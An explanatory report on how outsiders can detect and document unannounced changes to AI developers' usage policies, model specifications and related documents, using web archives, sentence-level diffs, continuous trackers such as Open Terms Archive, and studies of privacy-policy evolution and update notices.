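# Detecting and constraining unannounced changes to AI developers' usage policies and model specifications

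## What the documents are and how they can change unnoticed

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules for them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the company's models, and a model specification, which describes how the models should behave. The companies can rewrite these rules at will. But a business may design a product to fit the usage policy, and a member of the public may count on the same policy to prevent certain uses of a model. If a rule changes and they don't learn of it, they will keep relying on a rule that no longer applies. Outsiders therefore need ways to detect such changes and to hold developers to their rules, or at least to make them give fair notice before dropping one.

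### The five documents

The terms of service are the contract between a provider and its users. The provider writes them, and an individual accepts them by using the product, with no chance to negotiate. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, cover individuals who use ChatGPT, while businesses sign a separate agreement. The contract usually includes other documents. OpenAI requires users to follow its usage policy and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract. Anthropic may revise these terms at its discretion, and anyone who keeps using Claude after the new text is posted has agreed to it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) counted 21 documents in the consumer terms of six AI services, even though it included a linked document only if the provider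 clearly made it part of the terms.

The usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, sets rules for the people who use a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, applies to anyone who submits input to the company's products. This includes customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and end users of other companies' products built on Claude, who may never have dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic extends the policy to these customers and users through contracts. Its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's Vertex cloud platform made the policy part of the contract by reference, reserved Anthropic's right to update it, and required each customer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its own users complied (Anthropic, 2024). Customers who signed therefore agreed in advance to rules that Anthropic had not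 yet written, though a court might not enforce every later update.

AI developers put their usage restrictions in different kinds of documents. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies that 30 developers had in April 2024, checking each developer's terms of service first, then its main model's licence, then any separate document that either made binding. Fifteen developers, including Midjourney and Perplexity, had put their restrictions in the terms of service. Ten, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had a standalone policy. The other five, including Meta, had put the restrictions in the licence for downloading the model. Monitoring only standalone policies would therefore have covered a third of these developers.

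The policies also differed in content. Klyman sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy covered 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, covered six. According to Klyman, developers wrote these policies without input from users or outside partners. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described a more open process, in which the company evaluates its policies with policymakers, subject experts and civil society.

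A model specification covers how the model should behave, while a usage policy covers what users may do with it. The two can differ. Klyman notes that many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users to generate impolite text. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its specification is mainly for human readers, including its own staff, users, researchers and policymakers. Anyone at the company may propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution*, mainly for Claude itself, and the company uses it in training.

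Outsiders rely on OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution to tell intended behaviour from faults. Neither company guarantees that its models will behave as described. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe how its models should behave zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI's Terms of Use do not mention the Model Spec, so an ordinary user has no obvious contractual right to the behaviour it describes.

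A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards as those capabilities grow. The developer both writes the framework and has to follow it. Governments and the public rely on it because they would bear much of the damage if a company released a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, is also absent from the Terms of Use.

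The system prompt is the hardest of the five to observe. It consists of standing instructions that a provider gives a model before the user's first message. OpenAI writes one for ChatGPT, and a business that builds a product on the same model writes its own. Users often cannot read these instructions. A provider can change a product's behaviour by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model or changing a public page. OpenAI commits in the Model Spec never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, but nobody can check whether it keeps that commitment by reading the Model Spec.

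A change to one document can also lead to changes in another document or in a model. Klyman cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which describes removing some material that violated the company's usage policy from the training data. An edit to a usage policy may therefore shape a later model, and until then the policy and the behaviour will not match.

### Six forms of silent drift

Silent drift is a change in published rules, or in how a developer applies them, without notice that would let affected outsiders learn of it. A developer can announce a change and still fail to give such notice. For example, Anthropic offers to email people when it updates its usage policy, which helps customers who have signed up but does little for people the policy protects who have never visited the site.

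The table gives an invented example of each form of drift, with a method that could detect it. A snapshot is a copy of a web page saved at a recorded time. A diff compares two versions of a text and marks the additions, deletions and alterations. A pinned model version is a fixed, dated version of a model that customers can keep using after newer ones appear.

| Form of drift | Invented example | Method that could detect it |
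|---|---|---|
| Unannounced edit | A developer deletes a ban on debt collection from its usage policy and leaves the date at the top as it was. | A diff of snapshots from before and after |
| Announced update whose summary omits a relaxation | The notice promises "clearer rules on fraud". The new text also drops a ban on tenant screening. | A diff of the two full texts, checked against the summary |
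| Rule moved to another document | A ban on gambling apps leaves the usage policy and reappears in a help-centre article, in weaker words. | Snapshots of all linked documents, and a search for the missing rule |
| New reading of unchanged words | "Medical advice" stays on the prohibited list, but staff stop applying the term to dosage calculators. | Enforcement records, appeal decisions and customers' reports |
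| Private exception for one customer | A police force signs a contract that waives the ban on face recognition. | Procurement records, court filings, leaks or compulsory disclosure |
| Changed behaviour under unchanged text | The specification still calls for neutral answers on tax policy. After an update the model favours one side. | The same questions at intervals, with a pinned model version for comparison |

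Diffs can expose unannounced edits, incomplete summaries and moved rules if somebody saved the old text. They cannot detect changes that leave the published wording the same.

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) condenses a long revision into four bullet points, and Anthropic presented its 2025 notice as a summary of "some of the changes". Someone who reads only these summaries can't tell whether either company hid a relaxation of its rules, though summarizing alone is not evidence that either did.

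It is hard to notice when a rule moves from one document to another, because developers maintain so many documents. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists separate policies on advertising, commerce, health privacy and many other subjects. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared five providers in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) and found Google's rules especially scattered. They could find only a general policy on generative AI, and none specific to Google's Gemini models.

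Moving a rule from one document to another can also change its force, even if its wording stays the same. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prevail over a customer's main agreement wherever the two conflict, so a sentence that OpenAI adds to them can override an unchanged contract. If a developer moves a prohibition from a licence to a model card, the information sheet that accompanies a model, it probably stops binding anyone, since model cards, as Klyman points out, are not enforceable contracts.

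A developer can change how it applies a vaguely worded rule without changing the text. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred certain dangerous uses, including those related to the operation of "heavy machinery", but did not define the term. Klyman argues that a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot would plausibly have been in breach. If Meta had ignored such companies one year and enforced the licence against them the next, the licence would not have shown the change. Enforcement records could show it, but developers disclose little about enforcement. Of the 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, ten disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, and only seven disclosed whether they give users a justification when they take action.

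Private exceptions are a borderline case, because developers do announce that they make them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and it runs programmes that offer adjusted safeguards to verified cybersecurity and life-science users. Readers can therefore tell that the published rules do not apply to everyone, but not which customers have an exception or when it began. Private contracts can also be stricter than the public text. Klyman describes models released under licences that do not restrict use, whose commercial customers may have accepted unpublished restrictions.

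Changes in behaviour call for a different kind of caution, because a model's behaviour never matches the published text perfectly. OpenAI explains that training may lag behind a revised Model Spec, may teach the model something unintended, and cannot cover every situation. One answer that departs from the specification is therefore weak evidence of drift. A consistent difference between answers to the same questions at two dates is better evidence. Pandit and colleagues read the terms of six services as a consumer in the European Union would. All six promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Claude's general-access models and acknowledge that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so unusual behaviour in one of those models may not depart from any published document.

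### Tightening and loosening

Making a usage policy stricter burdens the developer's customers, while making it more permissive may harm third parties. If a developer adds tenant screening to its prohibited uses, a company that sells a screening tool must redesign it, switch to another model or risk losing its account. If the developer lifts a ban on tracking people without their consent, its customers gain an option that harms the people they track. Those people have no contract with the developer, and they may never find out which model the tracker used.

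OpenAI's terms promise to notify customers mainly of changes that hurt them. Its Terms of Use promise at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that "materially adversely impact" the user. All other changes take effect as soon as the company posts them. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's agreement for business customers similarly requires the company to tell a customer when an update materially reduces what the service can do, and the customer may then end the contract. Lifting a prohibition rarely hurts the user and takes nothing away from the service, so on their plain wording neither clause would normally require advance notice of it. OpenAI has in practice done more than these clauses require, and voluntarily announced its latest usage policy 30 days before it took effect. Customers have good reason to complain about a new restriction but little reason to draw attention to a relaxation that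 benefits them, so a relaxation is probably more likely to pass without comment.

The division is not clean. Stricter rules can hurt outsiders. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", which restricts researchers whose findings might protect other people. Klyman makes a similar point about bans on drug-related content, which may hinder social services that try to reduce harm among drug users. A single update can also tighten some rules and loosen others, as Anthropic's did in August 2025 when it added prohibitions on cyberattacks and narrowed its ban on political content. The terms "tighter" and "looser" fit model specifications even less well. A new default that makes a model more flattering is neither, yet it affects every user who has not asked for something else.

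### Why developers revise their rules

Many revisions are sensible, and some are overdue. New capabilities create new ways to do harm. Anthropic wrote its cybersecurity prohibitions after releasing agentic tools, which take actions on a computer for the user, and publishing a report on malicious uses of Claude. Developers also correct rules that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic had banned all lobbying and campaign content, and users told the company that the ban was blocking policy research and civic education. Legislators and regulators force other changes. According to Klyman, Chinese regulatory guidance from February 2024 listed 31 safety risks that developers had to prohibit.

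Some guidance goes out of date. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and OpenAI reports that its newer models learn to do this in training. Askell and colleagues expect that parts of the constitution will later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". A developer that could never revise such a document could not correct its mistakes and would have a strong incentive to publish less.

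The case for notice rests on material changes, those that matter to the rights, duties or decisions of someone who relies on the document. OpenAI's usage policy has a dated public changelog going back to 2021, and one entry mentions "small copy and ordering edits". If a company emailed every customer about edits that small, customers would soon learn to ignore its emails. But a developer's reasons for making a material change do not justify leaving it unannounced. OpenAI makes this point itself when it argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". That constraint applies only to changes in the text, so a developer can still reinterpret a rule or make a private exception without disclosing it.

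## What web archives show about the evolution of privacy policies

Developers usually publish a new version of a policy at the old version's web address, so readers can compare the two only if somebody saved the earlier text. The best-known archive of old web pages is the Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive, which saves copies of pages at irregular intervals. Researchers have used these copies for years to study privacy policies, in which companies explain what personal data they collect and what they do with it. Privacy policies are similar to usage policies in that the same companies publish both, often in the same part of their websites, and rewrite both.

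### Rebuilding a policy's history

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, applied the method to companies that offer large language models. They started with 19 providers and kept 11, from five countries, dropping those without wide international use or documents in English. Up to August 2025, they collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, such as help articles about model training. The 74 versions come from only nine providers, because Google's and Meta's privacy policies cover their entire businesses and the team took only AI-specific supplements from those two. OpenAI supplied 22 versions and Anthropic 13, while ByteDance supplied one, so there was no other version to compare it with.

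To trace a privacy policy's history, researchers first have to find every address it has had. OpenAI moved its privacy policy from one directory to another, so a search under the current address alone would have missed the early versions. Tao and colleagues found the old address in the Wayback Machine's site map, a list of the pages it holds for a domain. *PolicyLR* (2024) collected app makers' privacy policies from before and after a change in European law. Several of the current addresses had not existed in 2017, so the researchers had to look for those policies starting from archived home pages.

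The Wayback Machine can list all its captures of an address, with the date and time of each to the second. It normally alters saved pages, for example by rewriting links to work inside the archive. *Collecting 16K archived web pages from 17 public web archives* (2019) explains that adding "id_" after the timestamp in a capture's address retrieves the unaltered file. Tao and colleagues downloaded their captures with a program called Waybackpack, retried each failed download up to three times and discarded captures that were still faulty. They removed footers and other text outside the policy, and kept only the earliest capture of each distinct text.

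They then split each version into sentences and compared it with the version before it, using four rules:

1. Ignore sentences that are identical in both versions.
2. Pair each remaining old sentence with the most similar new sentence that is still free.
3. If the pair's similarity score is above 0.5, label it a modification. Otherwise, label the old sentence a deletion.
4. Label every new sentence that is left over an addition.

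The team settled on 0.5 after checking the results of a pilot study by hand. The rules produced 3,463 edits. Two of the researchers sorted these by subject, such as data collection or model training, and agreed on 92.8% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92. Tao and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to most edits being additions, which often came in groups and were easy to classify. The team did not test agreement on the harder question of which edits leave users worse off.

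### Why a similarity score cannot measure importance

Mistral, a French developer, once wrote that it would "use best practices to filter out" personal information from public data. In a later version "best practices" became "good practices". The software that Tao and colleagues used to compare sentences calculates

similarity = 2M / T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. Each version of the quoted fragment has 32 characters, counting spaces, and all of them match except the four letters of "best" and "good". A character-by-character comparison therefore gives 2 × 28 / 64 = 0.875. That is above 0.5, so the rules correctly pair the two and label the edit a modification. The full sentence would score higher still, because more of it stayed the same. But nothing in the score indicates that Mistral lowered the standard it had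 set itself.

The table applies the formula to this edit and to three others that Tao and colleagues report, using only the words shown.

| Edit | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI inserts "only" into "store personal information in the course of" | 0.945 | Limits when it may store data |
| Mistral changes "use best practices to filter out" to "use good practices to filter out" | 0.875 | Weakens a promise |
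| OpenAI changes "we may aggregate" to "we aggregate", and later changes it back | 0.857 | Makes a statement firmer, then vaguer again |
| Several providers change "personal information" to "personal data" | 0.667 | Adopts the European legal term |

The change of terminology has the lowest score because it altered the text most, but it probably matters least to users. Sorting edits from most to least changed text would therefore put some of the most important ones at the bottom of the list.

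Ignoring edits below a minimum size causes a worse problem. Two of the large earlier studies, described below, counted a policy as updated only if its full text was at most 95% similar to the previous snapshot. Mistral's policies average about 2,500 words, so the company could replace roughly 120 words in one without the change counting as an update. The threshold made sense for measuring how a new law affected thousands of websites, where small corrections would have been noise, but it is far too coarse for monitoring a single developer.

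Sentence alignment also works poorly on text that has been heavily rewritten or moved. If a developer rewrites a sentence so heavily that the score falls to 0.5 or below, the rules record a deletion and probably an unrelated addition. If it moves a passage to another document, the rules record only a deletion. In February 2025, for example, xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into a separate addendum, and Mistral moved its information on outside service providers to another part of its site. A reader who compared only the main policies might have concluded that both companies had dropped the material. The software can find possible material changes, but someone still has to check them against the supplementary documents.

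### What the large studies found

Interest in archived privacy policies grew when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) used monthly snapshots of 6,278 English-language policies to compare a version of each from before the law with one from after it. More than 45% of the policies changed between March and July 2018. Policies of websites popular in the EU grew by an average of 35% in word count, and those in a worldwide sample by 25%. The longer policies were not reliably better. Across seven automated checks of compliance with the law, an average of 15.1% of the EU policies improved and 10.3% got worse.

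Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, worked on a much larger scale. They gathered 1,071,488 policies from more than 130,000 websites, covering over two decades, and took at most one snapshot of each site per half-year. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. Its reading level on the Flesch-Kincaid scale rose from 11.9 to 13.2. This scale estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

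grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

A score of 13 corresponds roughly to the first year of college. Since the formula uses only sentence length and word length, it can't detect when a short, plain sentence contains a large exception. *More Data Types More Problems* (2023) reused the dataset and reported an average of 8.4 snapshots per website. That is enough to follow trends across the web but leaves long gaps in the history of any one policy.

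*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) covered fewer sites more closely. It used 56,416 distinct texts from 1996 to 2021, with up to one snapshot of each site a month. The snapshots came from the archive until March 2020, when Wagner began downloading the live pages monthly. Wagner counted a policy as updated if even one sentence changed. By that measure, roughly 20% of sites updated their policies in a typical month between 2005 and 2017, and more than 40% did so in mid-2018. Many of these updates may have been trivial, since a new date at the top of the page would count.

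Wagner also recorded how companies said they would announce changes. In 2021, 73% of policies addressed the subject. Of these, 22% promised a personal notice and 37% a notice on the website. Another 34% said the notice would appear in the privacy policy itself, so a user would have to reread the policy to discover that it had changed.

Software licences, another kind of standard contract, also change. Between 2003 and 2010, 39% of 264 consumer licences materially changed at least one term, and some changed as many as 14. On average, the licences became more favourable to the seller and several hundred words longer. Terms that courts increasingly enforced also became more common. In *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler studied changes over seven years and interviewed companies' lawyers. They found that sellers were more likely to revise a term if they could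 learn about its costs and risks from experience. If AI developers behave the same way, they are most likely to change the rules that produce complaints, disputes and enforcement cases, so a monitor with limited time could start with those.

### How LLM providers' policies changed

The claim that LLM providers' privacy policies are unusually long is weak because it depends heavily on the baseline. Tao and colleagues report that these policies average 3,346 words, about 54% more than the average of 2,178 words for general websites in March 2019. The general average comes from the dataset of Amos and colleagues, which includes many little-visited websites. Wagner's average was 3,599 words for the same month and 4,191 by March 2021, both higher than the LLM providers' average. Wagner suggests that the two datasets differ because less popular sites tend to have shorter policies, or because Wagner's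 method retrieved more complete texts. Wagner's sample seems the fairer comparison because LLM providers are prominent companies.

The evidence on reading level is stronger. The median grade level was 14.77 in 2023, 15.66 in 2024 and 15.74 in the first eight months of 2025, well above the 13.2 that Amos and colleagues found for 2019. However, part of the rise may come from new entrants, because the yearly medians do not cover a fixed group of companies. The first xAI and DeepSeek policies in the dataset date from November 2023, and the first Alibaba policy dates from January 2025.

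Edits clustered in the sections on the data that companies collect themselves and on users in particular regions. Some of the most revealing edits were reversals, which readers cannot detect from the current text. In September 2022, OpenAI listed "other users" among the third parties who might receive personal information. It removed the entry in the next version and later restored it with examples, such as shared ChatGPT conversations. Other edits made the text less specific. OpenAI renamed its section on California privacy rights "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to California's privacy act with "local law". The new wording can cover several states but makes it harder for Californians to tell which law applies.

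To see what prompted the changes, Tao and colleagues compared the versions with a timeline of 18 product releases and regulatory actions. Several updates coincided with launches. In December 2023, around a product launch, Mistral replaced its statement that it "does not collect private or customer data" with a description of the data it collects. Responses to regulators usually took longer. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI added an explanation of its legal grounds for processing data. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data to train xAI's Grok model, and nearly three months later xAI added a section for European users. The 2023 US executive order on AI had no visible effect on the policies, perhaps because it was aimed mostly at federal agencies.

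Tao and colleagues present these links as correlations. The timing alone is weak evidence, because OpenAI and xAI each produced a new version about every two and a half months on average, so one would probably have followed any given event within three months by chance. The content of the edits is better evidence, because OpenAI's new text dealt with the legal grounds that the Italian authority had questioned, and xAI's dealt with the region whose regulator had sued. A study could test the link more rigorously by checking whether edits on a regulator's subject become more common after it acts.

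### What the archive misses

If a developer makes an edit and reverses it between two captures, the archive has no record of it, and two separate edits in the same gap look like one. Services that check a page twice a day have much smaller gaps. The archive can also lack the policy altogether. Amos and colleagues started from 5.2 million archived home pages and obtained a policy for about a quarter of them. Most of the failures had causes other than gaps in the archive, and many home pages had no link to a policy. In 5.2% of cases, the home page linked to a policy but the archive had no copy of it from the same half-year.

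A capture date records when the archive saved a page, which may be weeks after the developer changed the text. Suppose the archive has the old wording on March 3 and the new wording on May 20, and the new version gives May 1 as its effective date. The developer may have posted it on March 4, with eight weeks' notice, or on May 19, after the effective date had passed. The captures alone do not show which. Checking whether a company kept a promise of 30 days' notice therefore requires captures close to the day of posting, or independent evidence such as an email to customers. Tao and colleagues plotted changes by capture date and noted that these dates do not strictly match the effective dates in the policies.

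Pages built with scripts cause a different problem, because an archive may save the basic page without the content that the scripts would have added. *Exploring the Intersections of Web Science and Accessibility* (2019) gives an example. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia covered its site with a protest page against a proposed US law on online piracy. The Internet Archive saved Wikipedia that day, but its copy does not show the protest. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) examines the errors that arise when an archive replays such pages. The page itself can be correct while the data that fills it is wrong. An archive is more likely to preserve a policy correctly if the full text is in the main file than if sections load when the reader clicks on them.

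Wagner's software could not analyse policies published only as PDF files. It also missed policies on some sites that ask visitors to choose a language first, and policies behind links labelled only "here". OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, so a researcher who follows only the general policy will miss changes that apply to Europeans.

Website owners can also keep their pages out of the archive. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) reports that the Wayback Machine at the time followed robots exclusions, a site's instructions for automated visitors to stay away, even for pages it had already saved. It also let owners request removal. Under such rules, a developer could remove its policy history from public view. The paper notes that another service, archive.is, complied only with copyright takedown requests, and did so inconsistently.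 An outsider who saves a policy on both services is less exposed to a single removal.

By 2026 the Wayback Machine had saved its trillionth page, according to Elbsides' *'We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia'* (2026), the abstract of a security conference talk. That total doesn't show how often the archive captured a particular company's policy, so a researcher should check the capture dates for that policy's URL before concluding that nothing changed.

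### Tampering and evidence in court

An archived page can also mislead because someone has tampered with it. UW Security Lab's *Rewriting History* (2017) presents a demonstration by Ada Lerner, Yoshi Kohno and Franzi Roesner in which a 2011 snapshot of a website temporarily displays content from 2017. An attacker does not need to break into the archive to do this, because a saved page may still request a file from the live web, and whoever controls that file's address can decide what the reader sees.

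*The Power to Never Be Wrong* (2025) finds that the problem persists and describes two kinds of attack. In one, a website recognises an archive's software and hides content from it or gives it different content. In the other, an attacker changes how a page appears after the archive has saved it. TU Braunschweig (2025), where one of the researchers works, reports that the team tested eight well-known archives and found flaws that allow attackers "to lie about the past". The first kind of attack is the greater concern with AI developers, because they control the sites that publish their policies. A developer could keep giving the archive an old policy while customers saw a new one. The experiments show that such deception is possible, but they are not evidence that any AI developer has tried it.

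Several precautions make a snapshot more trustworthy. Reading the unaltered archived file avoids most replay errors, because the researcher doesn't have to run the page's scripts. Two copies from different archives, or one from an archive and one from an ordinary browser, are harder to falsify than a single copy. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) deals with fixity, which means that a stored file has not changed. To check this, a researcher can compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compute it again later. If the two codes match, the file is almost certainly the same. This check can detect later tampering, but not whether the website gave the archive a false page.

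Courts have accepted archived pages as evidence, but in the United States the party offering a snapshot has to show that it is what the party says it is. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court approved the use of Wayback Machine screenshots after an Internet Archive employee explained how the archive captures pages and compared the screenshots with its own records. Such testimony establishes that the archive held the page, but not by itself that every customer saw the same text or what day the company posted it. The paper on fixity also cites a legal analysis that left open whether an archived page counts as a duplicate of the original, a doubt that could keep some snapshots out of evidence. In a dispute over a changed policy, a snapshot will therefore be more persuasive alongside the company's own emails, changelog or dated copies.

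### From privacy policies to usage policies

Tao and colleagues excluded usage policies from their collection, so their numbers don't directly measure how often developers change the rules for customers. Their method should carry over well, though. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, applied it to AI companies' policies on how outside researchers may report security flaws. They followed 48 companies whose policies mentioned flaws specific to AI, using archived pages and the changelogs of platforms that handle such reports, and extracted 205 changes to the parts concerning AI. Two of the companies had no archived pages, so the researchers dated those companies' changes from public announcements.

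The findings about why privacy policies change apply less well to usage policies. The GDPR specifies much of what a privacy policy must contain and allows large fines, which helps explain the surge of edits in 2018 and the changes at OpenAI after the Italian ban. Few laws specify the contents of a usage policy in similar detail, so regulation is less likely to cause such visible changes to it. Product launches are a more plausible cause of changes to both kinds of policy, since a new capability can require new rules on data and misuse at the same time.

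The coding and the software would also need changes. Tao and colleagues sorted edits into categories designed for privacy, which don't cover bans on weapons development or tenant screening. Klyman's 127 categories of prohibited use would be a better starting point. Amos and colleagues removed lists before calculating reading levels. Usage policies consist largely of lists, so removing them before comparing policies would discard the prohibitions themselves. Even a program that keeps the lists can miss changes if it treats each item as a separate sentence. If "gambling" moved from a list of banned uses to a list of uses that need approval, its wording would stay the same, and a program following the first of the four alignment rules would ignore the move.

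## Continuous trackers, and whether notice is given and read

A continuous tracker checks a chosen list of documents on a fixed schedule and records each change, whereas the Wayback Machine saves pages at irregular intervals. Open Terms Archive, a free and open-source system for tracking the terms of online services, does this for dozens of AI products. Any organisation can run the software on its own server and choose its own documents. The European Commission has run its own copy since December 2023.

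### How Open Terms Archive works

Tracking starts with what Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* calls a declaration. This short file names a service and a type of document, gives the document's web address, and includes a selector, a pattern that picks out the part of the page containing the terms. The software fetches the page several times a day and stores each copy as a snapshot. It then extracts the selected text from the snapshot, removes leftovers such as advertisements and navigation links, and filters out anything that changes on every visit, such as tracking codes inside links. The software records a new version only if the remaining text differs from the last stored version, so a new cookie banner should not be recorded as a change to the terms.

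Each collection has a public database of versions. A reader can open the folder for a service, choose a document and click "History" to see a list of changes, newest first. Selecting a change shows a diff, with deleted words in red and added words in green. Open Terms Archive sorts documents by topic rather than by the titles companies give them, which makes it easier to compare the same kind of document across companies.

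Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* describes three ways tracking fails when websites change. A page may become unreachable because the company moved it or blocked the tracker, so no snapshot is saved. The selector may stop matching the page, so the software saves a snapshot but can't extract the terms. Or the filters may fail, so the history fills with meaningless changes. Volunteers can repair the last two by correcting the declaration and extracting the versions again from the stored snapshots. They can't recover a missing snapshot from the tracker's own records, though another archive may have a copy of the page.

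A tracker also follows only the documents that someone has added to its list. If a developer moves a prohibition to a new help-centre article, the tracker does not cover that article until a volunteer notices and adds it.

### The generative-AI collections

Two of the project's collections focus on generative AI. The law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started the first in September 2023 to see how well the terms of AI services complied with draft laws. Volunteers later took it over, and Open Terms Archive lists 48 services and 141 documents in it, from the European Union and China. Tracking continued after December 1, 2025, which the collection's page gives as the end date. According to Open Terms Archive's machine-readable list, captures moved on that date from a server in London to one in Dublin and continued the next day.

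A research group at the University of Bremen started the second collection on November 11, 2025. It covers 56 documents from 12 services, in the English versions that apply in the EU, and Open Terms Archive lists its schedule as twice a day. The Bremen collection covers fewer companies than the older one but averages nearly five documents per service. The older collection averages about three, which is few for a large developer.

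The choice of region matters too. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) uses the project's records to compare companies' terms across jurisdictions. In 2025 LinkedIn began using members' profiles and public posts to train AI in the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong. It was already doing so everywhere else, including the United States. A researcher with only the European documents would have wrongly dated the practice to 2025.

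### How precisely a tracker can date a change

Both AI collections capture their documents every 12 hours, at half past midnight and half past noon by the server's clock. A developer must have posted a change at some point between the last capture of the old text and the first capture of the new one. If captures run every h hours and k captures in a row fail, the length of that gap is

gap = (k + 1) × h.

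Suppose a developer promises 30 days' notice and its new policy takes effect at the start of May 1. The tracker records the old text at 00:30 on April 5 and the new text at 12:30 the same day. No capture failed, so the gap is 12 hours, and the developer broke its promise by giving users only 25 to 26 days' notice. If the tracker had instead missed 14 captures over the previous week, the gap would be 15 × 12 = 180 hours, or seven and a half days, and the developer could have posted the new text as early as March 29. Users would have had between 25 and 33 days' notice, so the record would not show whether the developer kept its promise.

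The schedule also determines how many short-lived edits a tracker catches. If captures are evenly spaced and an edit goes online at a random moment, the chance of catching it is the time it stays online divided by the interval between captures, up to a maximum of 1. A working twice-daily tracker is certain to catch a text that stays up for three days. Monthly captures would catch it 10% of the time, and half-yearly captures, the most frequent that Amos and colleagues used in their study of privacy policies, less than 2%. But even a twice-daily tracker has a 25% chance of catching a text that stays up for three hours.

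These figures apply only to the date of posting. Captures of the policy page cannot show whether a company emailed its customers weeks earlier or not at all.

### Trackers that add judgement

A diff marks every changed word, but somebody still has to decide which changes matter. Contributors to the older AI collection can publish memos that explain what a change means for users. The Bremen team writes briefings for its Platform Governance Archive, including one about WeChat removing the word "permanent" from a promise to delete data. Ranking changes by similarity score would have put that edit near the bottom. Terms Watch uses AI to summarise changes in some of the Open Terms Archive collections, which makes them less work to review, but readers then depend on what the summaries include.

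The Midas Project, a self-described watchdog nonprofit, runs Watchtower to track violations of AI companies' safety policies as well as changes to them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts the project's recent cases into companies that evaded, ignored or changed their rules. Software that compares texts can find only the changes, because evading or ignoring a rule leaves its wording the same. To find the other cases, the project's staff compare the policies with what companies release and report. They also question the companies directly, and have asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for an updated model.

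That makes Watchtower more informative than a diff but also more open to dispute. The Midas Project is an advocacy group that lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its activities, and Gallagher's article argues that AI companies should not write the standards by which others judge them. Companies contest some of the group's readings. OpenAI, for example, maintained that the rule at issue in one case was ambiguous. Anyone can check Watchtower's claims about wording against archived copies, but its verdicts on whether a company broke a rule are arguments to weigh alongside the company's reply.

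Commercial trackers cover more companies. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* lists 59 AI platforms, although it marks monitoring as pending for five. Its archive is free to read, and the company sells alerts. It briefly describes each change and rates its importance. In September 2026 it reported that Mistral had narrowed the circumstances in which commercial customers can object to updates of their terms. This matters a good deal to those customers if the report is right. But the report is a single paragraph from a company that sells alerts, so a researcher should compare Mistral's own texts from before and after the change before relying on it.

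### Do companies give notice?

Researchers have to look beyond policy pages to find out whether companies tell users about changes. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examined 14 updates by YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in the United States, most of them from the project's own records. It searched news reports, company announcements and user forums for evidence of how and when each company had told its users. None of the four services is primarily an AI developer, but several of the updates concern AI, and the companies rewrite their rules in much the same way as AI developers do.

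The table shows the notice period for each update, calculated from the dates in the study's annex, and whether the team found that the company had emailed users.

| Update | Announced | Effective | Days' notice | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: uses conversations with AI to personalise advertisements | Oct 7, 2025 | Dec 16, 2025 | 70 | Yes |
| YouTube: limits paid services to the country of sign-up | Aug 12, 2025 | Sep 26, 2025 | 45 | Yes |
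| LinkedIn: shares data with Microsoft | Sep 28, 2025 | Nov 3, 2025 | 36 | Yes |
| TikTok: revises community guidelines | Aug 14, 2025 | Sep 13, 2025 | 30 | Yes |
| TikTok: adds a privacy policy for its ad network | Nov 6, 2025 | Nov 30, 2025 | 24 | No |
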